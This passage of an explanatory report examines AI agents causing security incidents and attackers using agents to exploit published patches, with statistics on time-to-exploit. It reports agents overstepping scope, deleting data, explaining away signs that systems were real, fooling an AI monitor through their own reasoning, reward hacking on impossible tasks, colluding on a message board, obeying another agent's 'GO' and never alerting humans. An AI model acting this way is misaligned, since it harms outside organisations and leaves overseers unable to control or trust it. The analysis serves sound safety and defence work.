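If there is a 5% chance that the "old" files include contracts that would cost $20,000 to replace, guessing costs $1,000 on average, far more than a minute of the manager's time, so the clerk should ask even if she is fairly confident. An agent following the same rule would ask before deleting folders but not before choosing a font.

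### A clear instruction that disappeared

Sometimes an agent loses an instruction after it has started work. A user told OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, only to suggest which emails to delete. A language model can work with a limited amount of text at once, so a long-running agent occasionally replaces its older text with a shorter summary, a process engineers call compaction. Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M report that OpenClaw lost the user's instruction during compaction and then deleted more than 200 emails.

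The user's instruction was clear, but after the compaction the agent was in the same position as if the user had never said whether it could delete anything. Better wording might not have helped, because a summary can omit any sentence. As with the code freeze at Replit, the rule existed only as text. A login that could read the mailbox but not delete from it would still have blocked deletion after the agent lost the instruction.

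### Four exercises that reached real companies

False statements in an instruction can be as dangerous as missing information. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, and published an assessment of the models' behavior.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise gave a model a fictional scenario and instructions to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner had left internet access on, although the prompts described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

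| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model assumed | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target | Other machines it found were part of the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's data | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It couldn't find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | The real company was taking part | Downloaded user records and, in the worst run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
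| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a way onto the internet early on | The internet was simulated | Published a malicious software package, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | The internet was a sealed replica | Broke into an outside system | It recognized a real company and stopped |

The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and none ended because somebody at Anthropic noticed. The public repository that hosted Mythos 5's package removed it in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The January run went unnoticed until August. The model in that run had used the same way out that the internal research model later found, apparently in June, so discovering the run earlier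 might have prevented the second incident.

Reports of agent failures usually don't include a count of the runs in which nothing similar happened, but one is available for these incidents. In its first search, Anthropic covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found six harmful runs, or about one in 23,500. That rate is reassuring about the average run, but most of those models probably never lost their target or ran out of permitted things to try.

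### Evidence that the models explained away

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad behavior, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. By September, Anthropic thought it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that favored continuing and for pursuing the task even when this could harm someone.

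Much of the support for this comes from Mythos 5. Researchers showed each tool result the model had received to a fresh copy of it, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three of its actions, about 1%. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

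That comparison is a little unfair to Mythos 5, because its instructions said it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to doubt signs of a real network. The fresh copies had no such instructions. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The researchers replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the network was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. It stopped trying to upload the package by its original route only when a tool's output explicitly identified the host as being on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays.

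The internal research model put more effort into testing whether the internet was real, spending roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) on it. It classified 31% of its evidence as pointing to a real network, whereas a fresh copy of the model classified 66% that way. It later stopped when it saw a real company's name, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

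A model's false assumption can also mislead its monitors. When Anthropic later ran an AI monitor over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only around 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning convinced it that everything was simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when the researchers removed that reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

### What a question would have exposed

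Nobody replied to the models during the exercises, so they had no one to ask. To see what an interruption would have done, Anthropic stopped the recorded runs at many points and inserted a question as if a person had asked it.

Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to be in the company's system. The researchers then asked one follow-up question: who had given that permission, and did it cover a real company's live system? The model conceded every time that the permission did not cover it. Without being asked, it had raised the question of ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays.

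Opus 4.7 also followed clear answers. In the unchanged replays, it took some action on the real site about 69% of the time. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, since the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read content. A firm note from the model's operator reduced the share to zero.

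Questions did much less for Mythos 5. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases it withdrew the admission, and in only 7% did it stop or limit what it was doing. A reminder to stay within the named systems worked better, but not for long:

| Position of the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
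| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Unlike OpenClaw's instruction, which had disappeared from the agent's text, this reminder was still there, but the model increasingly ignored it. Anthropic suspects that a model gains a kind of momentum from its own recent actions. If so, a rule at the top of a long task may have little effect by the time it matters.

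The internal research model would probably have stopped if its instructions had allowed it to. In another set of replays, the instructions let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. It ended the task every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the researchers started the replay later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time. Permission to stop seems to work best before the agent has started looking for another way to complete the task.

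The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times and kept looking for the flag between attempts.

These experiments cover very few incidents, and in the longer replays another AI model simulated the tools' replies. They also test what a model does when somebody questions it, not whether it will ask unprompted. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenHands do sometimes ask when a person is present.

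### Why carrying on pays

AI companies train agents partly by trial and error, giving a reward when an automatic grader accepts the result. If the grader awards 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability *g* of being accepted earns *g* on average, while stopping to ask earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more whenever *g* is above zero. The reward leaves out the harm from a wrong guess because the grader doesn't measure it, whereas the clerk's calculation included that harm.

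The effect is worse when the task is impossible. Honest work then earns 0 too, so the agent can earn a reward only in a way nobody intended. In one example OpenAI found in its training records, a task told an agent to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no function for doing so. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs for the model that later drove the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI hadn't meant to set impossible tasks, but it uses so many tasks in training that it struggles to ensure they all work.

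Customers' preferences can have the same effect. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included tasks with a legitimate obstacle, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on the safety tests of the time, so Anthropic released it.

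Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake. In a later comparison, the released model scored 4.1 on average for biased reasoning, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 worst, while a version trained on more such tasks scored 2.8. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty for questions, because the two original versions differed in both the tasks and the penalty. A company still has reasons to want such a penalty, since an agent that asks about everything is annoying, and a user who has answered ten trivial questions may approve the eleventh without reading it.

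Reward is probably not the whole explanation. Anthropic would expect biased reasoning to increase during training if the tasks directly rewarded it, but it found no increase. The company suggests that models may also lean towards thinking they are in a simulation because they so often are during training. In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Those two did so only when they said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

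### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, impossible tasks and a false assumption led hundreds of OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must attack a practice program through one specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

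OpenAI meant to keep the agents from communicating with each other, but they shared a service for downloading software. In May, during training, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note there asking whether another agent had it. Other agents found the note and replied.

People had several chances to stop this. OpenAI reports that in late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, an alert led responders to the board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and closed the security holes it had found. The rebuild also erased the board, whose importance the leaders of the response didn't yet understand. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board by the next day.

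Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The first message on the new board asked for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, sending over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

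By the morning of 9 July, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and thought the grader would also check how they had obtained each answer, which OpenAI's grader did not do. Wijk and colleagues point out that the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting what they had. They spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how that check worked. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in how the check worked.

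| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 July, evening | First message on the new board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials that somebody had left exposed online |
| 11 July, early morning | Agents first get data out of Hugging Face's servers |
| 11 July, afternoon | Agents run their own commands on the servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at once, probably because another process ended them |
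| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert starts the investigation that identifies the agents |

A request for help grew into an attack in a little over two days, and OpenAI took another eight days to notice. Meanwhile, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. The programmer Simon Willison notes in his account of the documents that Hugging Face still didn't know which AI model was responsible when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

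### A message board in one line

Wang and colleagues tested how little it takes to start this kind of coordination. They ran 70 agents on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in separate containers on an offline network. Half of the agents could not finish their task because they lacked a decryption key, which, according to a note, had gone to another agent by mistake. One line of a configuration file listed a shared message board, but the agents had no instructions about whether to use it.

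Eleven of the 35 blocked agents posted a request for their key, and the first request came 62 seconds after the first agent started. All 35 read other agents' posts. When the same line instead listed a read-only copy of some files, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

In this version, posting a request was hardly misconduct. A blocked employee who finds a noticeboard and asks for the missing key is doing what the clerk did. But the agents were asking other agents, which had no authority over the task. The requests also didn't help, because none of the 233 key holders across the experiments ever opened the board.

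The researchers then added a rule against messaging other workers, and 39 of 50 blocked agents (78%) posted anyway, compared with 31% before. Those runs also included a sentence about scoring that may have raised the pressure to finish, so the increase doesn't show that the rule encouraged posting. The experiment reproduces only the first step of the Hugging Face incident and doesn't measure how many of these agents would have gone on to attack anybody.

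### Does ambiguity excuse the agents?

Ambiguity explains most of what Opus 4.7 did. The real company's name almost matched the one in its instructions, and nobody had told it which systems were off limits. When it did have some indication of the limits, it mostly held back. A careless human tester might have made the same mistake, but would probably have stopped soon after seeing hundreds of real users' records. Ambiguity explains less of what Mythos 5 did, because stronger evidence changed what it wrote about its surroundings much more than it changed its actions.

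At Hugging Face, the limits were fairly clear. The instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw and said that any other approach would fail. Many agents recognized that the attack went beyond these limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside its intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in. Some refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner.

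Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which it did. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anybody. These findings may make the agents look better than they were, because the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the transcripts, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

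The agents were confused about who could give permission. One agent hesitated because its instructions didn't cover Hugging Face. Then another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first wrote, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents on shared tasks, and it now also trains them to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

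Clearer standing instructions probably would have helped. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. But agents in the message-board experiment broke an explicit rule, so a company shouldn't rely on instructions alone.

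The manager at the accounting firm could replace "clean up the old files" with "delete the duplicates in the Downloads folder". This removes the ambiguity about contracts, but the agent may still lack permission to open the folder. She should therefore also tell it to stop, leave everything as it is, and let her know if that happens. In training, OpenAI now rewards its models for doing this when a task is broken or impossible. This instruction works only if the agent can reach her and the stop command works, and the firm can test both before it gives the agent any files.

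## How quickly can attackers' agents turn a published fix into an attack?

In the best-documented case, an attacker using AI agents turned a published fix into an attack in just under four hours. On the afternoon of 31 August 2026, the attacker and a group of agents started from an empty folder and the fix for PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage printing. That evening the attacker broke into the first of at least 440 systems. The fix had been public for four days, but the owners of those systems hadn't installed it.

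### Why a fix gives away the flaw

A patch changes the part of a program that was wrong, so it shows an attacker where to look. Suppose an update to a payment program adds one line that rejects refunds larger than the original purchase. Anyone who compares the two versions learns that the old one paid such refunds and still does for customers who haven't updated. Vendors usually also publish an advisory describing the problem, so that customers can judge how urgent the update is. Craig Costello, a computer science professor interviewed for Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), points out that a patch is public as soon as it is released but protects only the customers who have installed it.

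The attacker still has to understand the flaw, write an exploit, find systems that run the old version, attack them, and move from the first machine to the rest of the network. Understanding a flaw and writing a reliable exploit used to take a specialist days or weeks. Moving through a network also took skill, because no two networks are alike. Finding and attacking targets was already quick before AI agents, because search services list the machines connected to the internet and a simple script can try an exploit on thousands of them.

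The time a customer has depends on how long the attacker waits before starting (*w*), how long it takes to develop an exploit (*d*), and how long it then takes to reach that customer's system (*q*). The customer escapes this attacker by installing the patch within

*w* + *d* + *q*.

Agents can shorten all three.

### The PaperCut campaign

On Thursday, 27 August, PaperCut published an advisory on two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a print server. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that attackers had already been using the flaws as zero-days against some customers. Within a day of the advisory, security researchers and the security company Huntress had used AI models to produce working exploits.

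The attacker behind the 440 break-ins started on the Monday. GreyNoise, a company that records attacks with a network of decoy systems, reconstructed much of the campaign to the second. It says the attacker was probably a Russian speaker and ran the agents in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:45 | The attacker creates a workspace and downloads the advisory and both versions of PaperCut |
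| 15:18 | First list of possible targets |
| 15:55 | Comparison of the two versions; first tests of exploits |
| 16:35 | A practice network with a vulnerable print server |
| 18:40 | First break-in, in Australia |
| 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts: 11 organizations in 26 seconds, 78 in the first hour |
| 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 systems entered |
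| 2 September, 15:46 | Last recorded break-in |

The 440 systems belonged to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries, plus some victims that GreyNoise couldn't identify. Almost half of the systems, 204, were in education. GreyNoise thinks this reflects who buys PaperCut more than which organizations the attacker wanted to target.

In this campaign, *w* was about four days, *d* was about four hours, and *q* ranged up to 45 hours. Customers had time to install the patch mainly because the attacker started late. If the attacker had begun as soon as PaperCut published the advisory, the first break-in could have come that same day. The attacker also took about a day and a half to work through the targets once the main campaign began. Roughly half of the victims were still untouched at the end of 1 September and would have escaped if they had installed the patch that day.

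People also slowed the attack at other points. Less than an hour and a half after the start, the attacker had to answer a request for permission to continue. The timeline then has no entries between 21:00 and 07:00 UTC (midnight to 10:00 in Moscow), so the attacker may have been asleep.

### How much of this was the agents' work?

The 26 seconds in the timeline are weak evidence about AI, because once an exploit works, an ordinary script can run it against many machines at the same time. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes such scripts, which the company's investigators found in a folder the attacker had left open to the internet. One script could work on 200 targets at once and retry the failures for up to 100 rounds.

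The AI's contribution is clearer in the work surrounding those scripts. Notes in the folder, apparently written by an AI assistant, record what it had tried, what had failed and what to do next. After the attacker interrupted a slow scan, the notes listed improvements, such as a quicker check for whether a machine ran PaperCut. Blackpoint Cyber concludes that the AI mainly reduced the human effort and did not supply a new kind of exploit. GreyNoise describes a larger role for the agents in the attacks themselves and writes that the attacker used hundreds of them.

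Repeating a failed attack unchanged would mostly have been a waste of time, for the same reason that paying the same invoice five million times finds few bugs. But the attacker's notes sorted failures by cause. One list from 1 September covers 291 targets:

| Result | Targets |
|---|---|
| The attack ran but the expected output never appeared | 161 |
| Commands ran, but creating an administrator account failed | 60 |
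| The server did not accept a change to its settings | 56 |
| The connection timed out | 12 |
| Other | 2 |

The notes then divided the 60 further by reason, such as the machine refusing permission or not running Windows, so the next version of the tool could try something different on each group. A person can do this too, but sorting hundreds of failures is tedious, and many attackers would probably have moved on to easier targets.

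The job may have been harder than it looks from the four hours it took. GreyNoise had seen the same server attacking products from five other companies since early July, so the attacker was not a beginner. The first steps also included an internet search for published exploits, and any it found would have provided some of the understanding. But Huntress and the other researchers also had working exploits within a day of the advisory, so this attacker was not the only one able to develop an exploit quickly.

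### Hundreds of break-ins, twelve takeovers

Breaking into a print server is only the start of a serious attack. The attacker collected login details from 280 of the 440 systems and deeper secrets, such as those that protect the operating system, from 147. In only 12 victim organizations did the attacker gain full control of the network. (The true number may be 13, because GreyNoise's table by country shows no takeover in Australia, where the timeline has the first one.)

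The successful takeovers took between five and 144 minutes. One American high school lost control of its whole network seven minutes after the break-in. Few schools have anyone who could notice an intrusion, understand it and disconnect the right machine in that time.

The agents took over 12 of 440 networks, or under 3%, but GreyNoise's figures don't include how many they tried to take over. GreyNoise found that the attacker had not followed up on every break-in, and that delays of several days before a takeover came only from the attacker's inaction. Ordinary defences did very well if the agents tried all 440 networks and failed in 428, but badly if they tried only 20 and succeeded in 12.

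There is better evidence for web application firewalls, which inspect requests before they reach a website and can protect customers who haven't installed the patch yet. GreyNoise reports that on the afternoon of 1 September, the attacker failed to get into at least one server behind Cloudflare's firewall. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often such firewalls work.

The attacker did not fully control the agents either. The instructions excluded 28 countries, including Russia, China and Brazil, yet GreyNoise's victim count includes 20 systems in eight of them. GreyNoise doesn't know why, but Blackpoint Cyber's account may partly explain it. The list of excluded countries changed during the campaign, and a later note to the agents excluded Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe from new target lists. Sixteen of the 20 systems were in those four countries, so the attacker may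 have noticed the mistake and tried to correct it. The free database that matched internet addresses to countries may also have put some systems in the wrong country.

The reason the limit failed hardly matters to the victims. Criminals who avoid hospitals, and governments that want to disrupt only one enemy's networks, also rely on their tools to stay within limits on whom they attack. An agent could ignore a list of excluded countries, as Replit's agent ignored a code freeze, and spread an attack further than anyone intended.

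### exploit_agent, which doesn't wait for a person to start

On 16 November, Google reported finding an attacker's system that could remove most of the wait, *w*. The system, called exploit_agent, was on a server that its operator had left exposed. It connected several AI models, some from large AI companies and some running locally. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop". Two months earlier, it had reported seeing no fully autonomous attacks of this kind on real targets.

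A system like this starts developing an exploit when a patch is released. If one had been monitoring PaperCut and had needed the same four hours, the first customers would have had until Thursday evening or Friday morning to update, depending on when the advisory came out. The actual attacker waited until Monday, so they also had the weekend to update.

Riley reports that Google expects attackers to find working from a published fix more efficient than looking for unknown flaws, because there is less code to examine. A large web application may have a million lines, while a patch might change twenty.

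It is much less clear how well exploit_agent worked. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that the attacker had used AI models to gain unauthorized access to organizations, but Costello describes only an "attempted break-in". The published accounts of Google's finding give no success rate or number of victims.

The server held victims' data, which suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. That data may not have come from exploit_agent, because the server also held scripts for guessing passwords, installing hidden remote-control pages on websites, and removing such pages left by rival attackers. Markovic quotes a Russian comment in the configuration file that describes the keys for the AI models as being for an "exploit_agent pilot", so this may have been a trial.

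*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an intrusion with no human involvement at any stage. Someone still installed the system, paid for or stole access to the models, and presumably chose what it should watch. But nobody had to approve each attack any longer, so the attacker did not need to be awake when a vendor released a patch.

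Automatically generated exploits may also fail. Otto notes that hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of two PHP patches in October, but most didn't work. A failed attempt does the attacker little harm, since they can try again, but it can warn the target. Google found that these tools are easier to detect than careful human attackers because they generate a lot of traffic and leave other traces. It expects them to become stealthier as the models improve.

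### What an exploit costs

CVE-Genie, an academic system of several AI agents, gives an estimate of how often agents succeed when they start from a typical published flaw, which neither PaperCut nor exploit_agent shows. It starts from a flaw's entry in the public CVE list, gathers the available information, builds a copy of the vulnerable software and tries to produce an exploit that demonstrably works. It succeeded for 428 of 841 flaws, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw.

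If that average includes failed attempts, the whole experiment cost about $2,330, or about $5.44 per working exploit. A specialist charging $100 an hour would have to write an exploit in just over three minutes to match that cost.

The owners of obscure software may lose the most as attacks get cheaper. Suppose a program has 50 customers and a criminal expects to make $20 from each, or $1,000 in all. Nobody would pay a specialist $5,000 for a week's work on it. If an agent can build the attack for $5.44, it is profitable even if it works on only one customer. Attackers' limited time was one of the accidental protections that kept latent defects harmless, and it protected small targets best.

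CVE-Genie's figure leaves out much of what an attack costs. The researchers worked on copies they controlled, with no firewall and no staff watching. The attacker who targeted PaperCut had an exploit that worked in a practice network, but it failed on hundreds of real systems. Finding targets and moving through their networks also cost money. CVE-Genie failed to exploit half of the flaws, though the models available now are much stronger than those of 2025. Defenders can get exploits for the same price, which would help them decide which patch to install first.

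Attackers already use AI to work on published flaws in bulk. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that APT45, a group linked to North Korea, was sending an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google judged that managing such a large collection would be impractical without AI.

### When a rumour is enough

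In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that his agents had worked out how to exploit a flaw from a rough idea of what it was, before a public patch existed. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "just the *rumour* of a security issue" seems to give attackers enough information.

A rumour of a flaw helps an attacker's agent in the same way as a patch, but provides less information. The agent learns that a flaw exists, which makes a long search worthwhile, and roughly where to look, which shortens the search. In the triggering formula, *p* for each attempt rises because the agent no longer tries things at random.

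This is awkward for open-source maintainers, because anyone can read their code. They commonly use an embargo, a period in which only a few trusted people know about a flaw while they prepare the fix. They can keep the exact bug secret, but it is harder to prevent hints, such as a remark in a chat room that the next release will fix something serious in file uploads. Simon Willison reads Madhavapeddy's experience as evidence that current embargo practices don't work when flaws can be discovered this quickly.

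One expert's experience can't show how common this is. Madhavapeddy knows the software far better than most attackers would, and he knew that the rumour was true. Attackers also hear false rumours, and would pay for searches that find nothing. Researchers could test this by giving agents the old code and vague descriptions of 50 real flaws, since fixed, and 50 invented ones, then recording how often and how quickly the agents find each real flaw. The agents would have to use models whose training ended before the fixes appeared.

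Attackers sometimes find a flaw without a published fix to guide them. Google's May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit let someone who already had a valid password skip the second step of a login. It worked because of an assumption about whom to trust that a programmer had written into the code. Fuzzers and similar tools mostly look for crashes, so they would have had little chance of finding this flaw, which didn't cause one. A language model can compare what the programmer apparently intended with what the code permits. Google believes AI was involved because of the style of the exploit's code, including a severity score that the AI seems to have invented. Google told the vendor about the flaw and may have prevented the attack.

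### Attacks that need no exploit

An attacker who finds a working key can skip the stages of understanding a flaw and writing an exploit. The defect stays dormant until somebody finds the key, and there is no advisory or patch to count from, so time-to-exploit can't measure these attacks.

In July, one of OpenAI's agents found Hugging Face credentials that would have worked just as well for a criminal.

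Login requirements can stall an agent that has no credentials, as another attack shows. An attacker in Zhuhai, China, told an agent running on a DeepSeek model to find and attack systems on the internet. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session from 7 May 2026 and found no human instructions after the initial task. The agent found targets and listed their weaknesses by itself. But Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that the agent's autonomous attacks initially stalled at systems that required authentication. The attacker then took over by hand, used what the agent had found, and stole data.

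Misconfigurations also affected how far the PaperCut attacker got. Some victims ran PaperCut on the server that controls their network, or under an account with control over the whole network. In those cases, the attacker needed no further exploit to take over the network after getting into the print server. Other victims had still not patched two flaws from 2021. PaperCut's August patch would have kept this attacker out of the print server, but it would have left those weaknesses in place for other attackers to use.

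Even if the accounting firm used PaperCut and installed the patch within an hour, its over-broad key would still be in the shared note. An attacker who got in some other way, perhaps with a clerk's stolen password, could have an agent read every shared document in minutes and try each key it found. No vendor will warn the firm about that key, because only the firm could know it exists.

There is little public data on how quickly attackers' agents find exposed keys. Researchers could measure this by leaving decoy keys in public files and on deliberately weak servers, then recording how long it takes someone to use each one. They would need to repeat the test every few months and distinguish agents from the simple scripts that have searched for exposed keys for years.

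## Do the statistics show that agents sped up attacks?

So far, the statistics don't show that agents sped up attacks. Attackers start using new flaws much sooner than they did in 2018, but most of that change came before AI agents could write exploits. The best statistical sign of agents is a rise in the number of attacks in the autumn of 2026.

### From 63 days to minus seven

The best-known figures come from Google's security company Mandiant. It measures time-to-exploit, which here means the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. An attack ten days before the patch counts as −10. Mandiant averages these numbers across the exploited flaws it has studied.

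The average time to exploit was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 for 2021–22. It dropped to five days in 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. It was −1 in 2024, and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that it was −7 in 2025.

The total fall is 70 days, and 58 days of it had happened by 2023. In *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, Timothée Chauvin calls AI models' ability to write exploits still "nascent" at the beginning of 2026. Mandiant doesn't attribute the 2025 figure to AI. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions that year still came from "fundamental human and systemic failures".

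Agents that read patches can't explain a negative average time from patch to attack, because an attacker who starts from a patch, like the one behind the PaperCut break-ins, always attacks after its release. The average falls below zero only when attackers use many flaws before the vendor has fixed them, and they were already doing that years ago. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a study for Mandiant, covered 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. Attackers had used 58% of them before a patch existed, and two others within hours of the patch.

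Professionals still do much of this work. The three flaws Mandiant's investigators saw most often in 2025 were all zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Mandiant links the Oracle attacks to a suspected criminal group, which sent victims extortion emails.

Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group. The 22 seconds in that headline is the median time they took to do so in 2025, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This drop also has an ordinary explanation. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the two groups now work together from the start, and the first often installs the second's malware during the break-in.

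### What moved the average

Mandiant's average fell by more than 90% between 2018–19 and 2023, but other measures of the same attacks changed much less.

| | 2018–19 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 60 | 138 |
| Share with an attack before the patch | 58% | 70% |
| Of the rest, share with an attack within a week of the patch | 29% | 29% |
| Of the rest, share with an attack within a month | 64% | 56% |
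| Average time-to-exploit | 63 days | 5 days |

*Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a short Google post (matthewnichols, 2024), gives the 2023 counts, and CPO Magazine gives the percentages for the rest. The 2018–19 percentages follow from Metrick and colleagues' figures. "The rest" means only about 25 flaws in the first period and 41 in the second, so the difference between 64% and 56% may be chance. Still, these figures show no sign that attackers had become quicker at turning a fresh patch into an attack.

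The big change was in the slow cases. CPO Magazine reports that at least a quarter of the flaws took more than six months in earlier years, but only two of the 41 did in 2023. Even one very slow case can raise an average a lot. One flaw in the 2018–19 study dated from 2010, but its first known attack came in 2019. If its patch was equally old, that flaw alone would add about 55 days to an average over 60 flaws.

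Mandiant's 2023 study covered only flaws disclosed that year, while the earlier study also included older flaws that attackers first used during the period it covered. Part of the fall from 63 days to five may therefore come from a change in which flaws Mandiant counted.

Average time-to-exploit can also fall because investigators get better at finding early attacks, even if attackers change nothing. Metrick and colleagues called their estimates conservative because the date of the first attack often stays secret and some early attacks go unnoticed. The number of zero-days doesn't suggest a sudden change in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 that year, within the range of 60 to 100 it has seen over the past five years.

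### Five flaws on different clocks

Other organizations get different results partly because they start the clock at a different moment.

| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch | First known attack | Mean |
| Figures in TechRadar | Public disclosure | First observed attack | Average, type unspecified |
| Zero Day Clock | Entry in the US vulnerability database | First known exploit | Median, with negative numbers set to zero |
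| Tenable, late 2017 | Defenders' first check for the flaw | Exploit becomes available | Median |

TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that the average time-to-exploit fell from 745 days to 44 in about five years, but Mandiant's average had already reached 44 days by early 2021. The median on Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the "collapse" of time-to-exploit, can never fall below zero. The site also starts counting late, because flaws reach the US database an average of 15.2 days after they are first disclosed, according to the security company Tenable.

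Tenable's *Quantifying the Attacker's First-Mover Advantage* found a median of −7.3 days in late 2017, almost the same as Mandiant's figure for 2025, but the two figures measure different things. Tenable's is the gap between exploits becoming available, after a median of 5.5 days, and defenders first checking their systems for the flaw, after a median of 12.8 days.

A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose researchers publish five flaws on day 0 and the US database lists them on day 15.

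| Flaw | Patch | First attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | Day 0 | Day −90 |
| B | Day 10 | Day 3 |
| C | Day 0 | Day 2 |
| D | Day 0 | Day 15 |
| E | Day 0 | Day 45 |

Counting from the patch, the five times are −90, −7, 2, 15 and 45 days. Their mean is −7 and their median is 2.

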